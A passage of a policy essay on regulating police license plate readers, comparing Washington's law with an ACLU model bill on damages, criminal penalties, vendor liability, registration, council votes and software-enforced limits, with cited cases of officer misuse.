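The ACLU's bill lets an injured person recover a lawyer's fee and either actual damages, including for mental suffering, or a fixed $1,000 in liquidated damages, whatever the size of the loss. In Washington, people can sue for money and court orders, and a judge may award legal fees, but there is no fixed sum. Many cases are therefore hardly worth bringing, because a driver whose location an officer looked up once has usually lost no money and may struggle to put a value on the intrusion.

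Under the $1,000 provision, the plaintiff must claim an injury to "his business, his person, or his reputation", and a court could decide that a search nobody noticed caused none. The bill also does not state whether the sum applies once or to each search, the ambiguity that proved so expensive under Illinois's biometric law. For the 600 searches in Bakely's case, damages would be either $1,000 or about $600,000, divided between her and her daughter. Neither text makes clear whether the city must pay when an officer breaks the law.

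Cities have reason to worry about the cost of damages. One unlawful area search covering an hour at a Norfolk camera would return about 350 vehicles, so damages of $1,000 per driver could total $350,000. A legislature could cap the total for a single search unless the violation was wilful, and let people recover larger losses if they can prove them.

At least eight states have made misuse of plate readers a crime. Washington punishes wilful and intentional misuse as a gross misdemeanour, which carries up to 364 days in jail. The ACLU's bill has no criminal penalty, and without a specific offence, prosecutors may have nothing to charge. Idaho's attorney general said he could not prosecute the Jerome County sheriff because misuse of plate readers was not a "standalone crime" in the state. Lartey reports that the San Jose officer lost his job but faced no charges, partly because California's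 law on unauthorised searches does not cover plate-reader data.

Sentences for misuse vary widely. A Florida officer who tracked his girlfriend received five years' probation and a $618 fine, while a former California deputy went to prison for six years after a jury convicted him of ten offences, including stalking. Penalties have not ended misuse. Georgia has a specific offence, yet *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that the state accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents in the Institute for Justice's database in late August. States that investigate and prosecute more officers also record more cases, so Georgia's count does not show that its law failed.

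A statute should also make vendors liable, because they control settings that many police chiefs do not understand. Washington treats a contractor's violation of its plate-reader law as a breach of the state's consumer protection act, so the attorney general can seek civil penalties. Private plaintiffs under that act must show harm to their business or property, which few drivers can do, but the plate-reader law also lets people sue directly, which may help them. A vendor could still try to make the city cover its losses by contract, but a legislature can void such terms.

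### Registration, reports and council votes

Registration gives a state a list of the systems it regulates. Officials don't always have this information. In Millcreek, Utah, they found a Flock camera on city property and could not work out who had installed it or who could see its data. Washington gave agencies 180 days from March 30, 2026, to register with the attorney general. The head of each agency must certify that the system complies with the law and that the agency has a policy and a documented training process. An agency that doesn't register may not use its plate readers.

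The weakness is that agencies certify themselves, and the act does not require the attorney general to inspect a system before accepting the certificate. Agencies also had to certify that they had policies by late September 2026, although the attorney general's model policies are not due until July 2027.

Washington's annual public reports must include camera locations, the results of the internal audit and the name of every government body that received data. Northampton's sheriff said that his office audits its searches monthly and had never referred a deputy for breaking the rules. The public can't judge a report of no misuse without knowing how thoroughly the agency checked, so agencies should have to publish how many searches they reviewed, how they chose them and how many case files they opened.

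Elected officials can question a surveillance system before it is in use and can be audited. Santa Clara County in California adopted an early local approval law in 2016, and Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco followed. These laws generally require police to publish a proposed policy and get a vote of the council or county board before they buy surveillance equipment. San Diego's similar 2022 ordinance also requires annual reports, which is why so much is known about its plate readers. Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), a news digest, lists a council resolution in Alexandria, Virginia, and a surveillance oversight bill in Atlanta, both under consideration in November 2026. Washington requires only that local police take steps to inform the public about a new system.

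Without such a law, police often sign the contract with no council vote, the lawyer Michael Soyfer said in *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026). He said departments often do little more than read the vendor's marketing and call another department that uses the product. When a resident asked the police chief at a Virginia college how its data was shared, the chief asked Flock. The company sent him talking points and said he could forward them, but they did not directly answer the question.

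A city council can depend on the vendor for information about a system, so approval works better if the city's own lawyers and technical staff report to the council first. Approval also goes out of date as the vendor adds functions. A council that approved license plate readers in 2023 did not vote to allow searches of footage by typing a description of someone's clothing. The law should require a new vote when the vendor adds a function that identifies or tracks people in a new way.

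| Tool | Washington's act | ACLU's model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the search log | Set by law, including purpose and case or call number | Not specified |
| Audit | Internal, once a year | Not required |
| Notice to people searched for | None | None, but owners may request their own vehicle's data |
| Exclusion of evidence | Knowing violations of section 3 | Any unlawful collection or disclosure |
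| Private suits | Damages and court orders, with legal fees at the judge's discretion | Actual damages or $1,000, plus legal fees |
| Criminal penalty | Gross misdemeanour for wilful misuse | None |
| Vendor liability | Specific duties, enforced through consumer protection law | No specific duties |
| Registration | With the attorney general | None |
| Annual public report | Yes | Yes |
| Council vote before purchase | Not required | Not required |

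Washington's package is better at detecting misuse, and the ACLU's gives stronger remedies to people who discover it. A legislature could combine the two without much difficulty.

### Rules that software can enforce

A violation can be punished only after someone discovers it, but software can prevent some violations even when no one is checking for them. It can delete readings on the 21st day, block a search that has no case number and keep sharing off until an authorised person turns it on.

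The sheriff's office in Riverside County, California, has a policy against hot lists that only their creator can open. But a spokesperson said that deputies commonly create personal lists, according to CalMatters' *Newsom just vetoed a bill to regulate license plate readers* (2025), and the office did not answer when asked whether any of those lists broke the policy. If the software made every list visible to a supervisor, deputies could not create lists that break this rule.

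Software could also block particular searches. A police officer in Shively, Kentucky, allegedly searched thousands of times for his child's mother although she had a protection order against him. A state system could check each search against the court's list of protection orders and withhold results for the car of anyone who has an order against the officer searching. This check should run on a state computer, because giving vendors a list of people in danger would create a new risk.

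These controls can check whether a field contains a valid number, but not whether the officer is telling the truth. Someone can also change them without the department's approval, which Mountain View's police said happened there. Outside auditors should therefore test the settings, for example by trying a forbidden search and looking for a reading the system should have deleted. Emergency searches need an override, and the software should report each use of it to a supervisor at once.

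Washington's act requires the software to enforce only the rules on sharing. It does not require the software to reject searches that lack a case number or to delete old readings automatically, so it relies on audits and penalties to enforce those rules.

### Objections from police and cities

A coalition of California police groups called Senate Bill 1013 "redundant and overly burdensome", arguing that departments already have access controls, audits and discipline. The League of California Cities also opposed the bill, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee. Some departments supervise their officers well, and internal audits have caught offenders in Georgia, Arkansas and South Carolina. But Norfolk had logs for two years without opening them, and California's auditor found serious gaps in all four agencies it examined.

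Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia, warned that rules that significantly limit plate readers could "chill the use of them altogether". An officer who fears prosecution over a typing error may hesitate to look for a missing child. Washington largely addresses that fear by limiting criminal charges to wilful and intentional misuse. Lawsuits are harder to address because a city may have to pay for a defence even when it wins. A statute could therefore require courts to promptly dismiss claims over harmless clerical mistakes.

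Small departments have a stronger objection to the cost. A force with six officers cannot spare one to read logs, and its auditor would probably be a friend of the person under review. A state could do the sampling for these forces and charge the vendor a fee for each camera. If California's 13 auditors cost $150,000 each and the state had 20,000 cameras, the fee would need to raise about $2 million a year, or $100 a camera. The cost per auditor and the number of cameras are guesses, but Norfolk pays Flock $2,500 a year for each camera, so even a fee several times higher would add modestly to that price.
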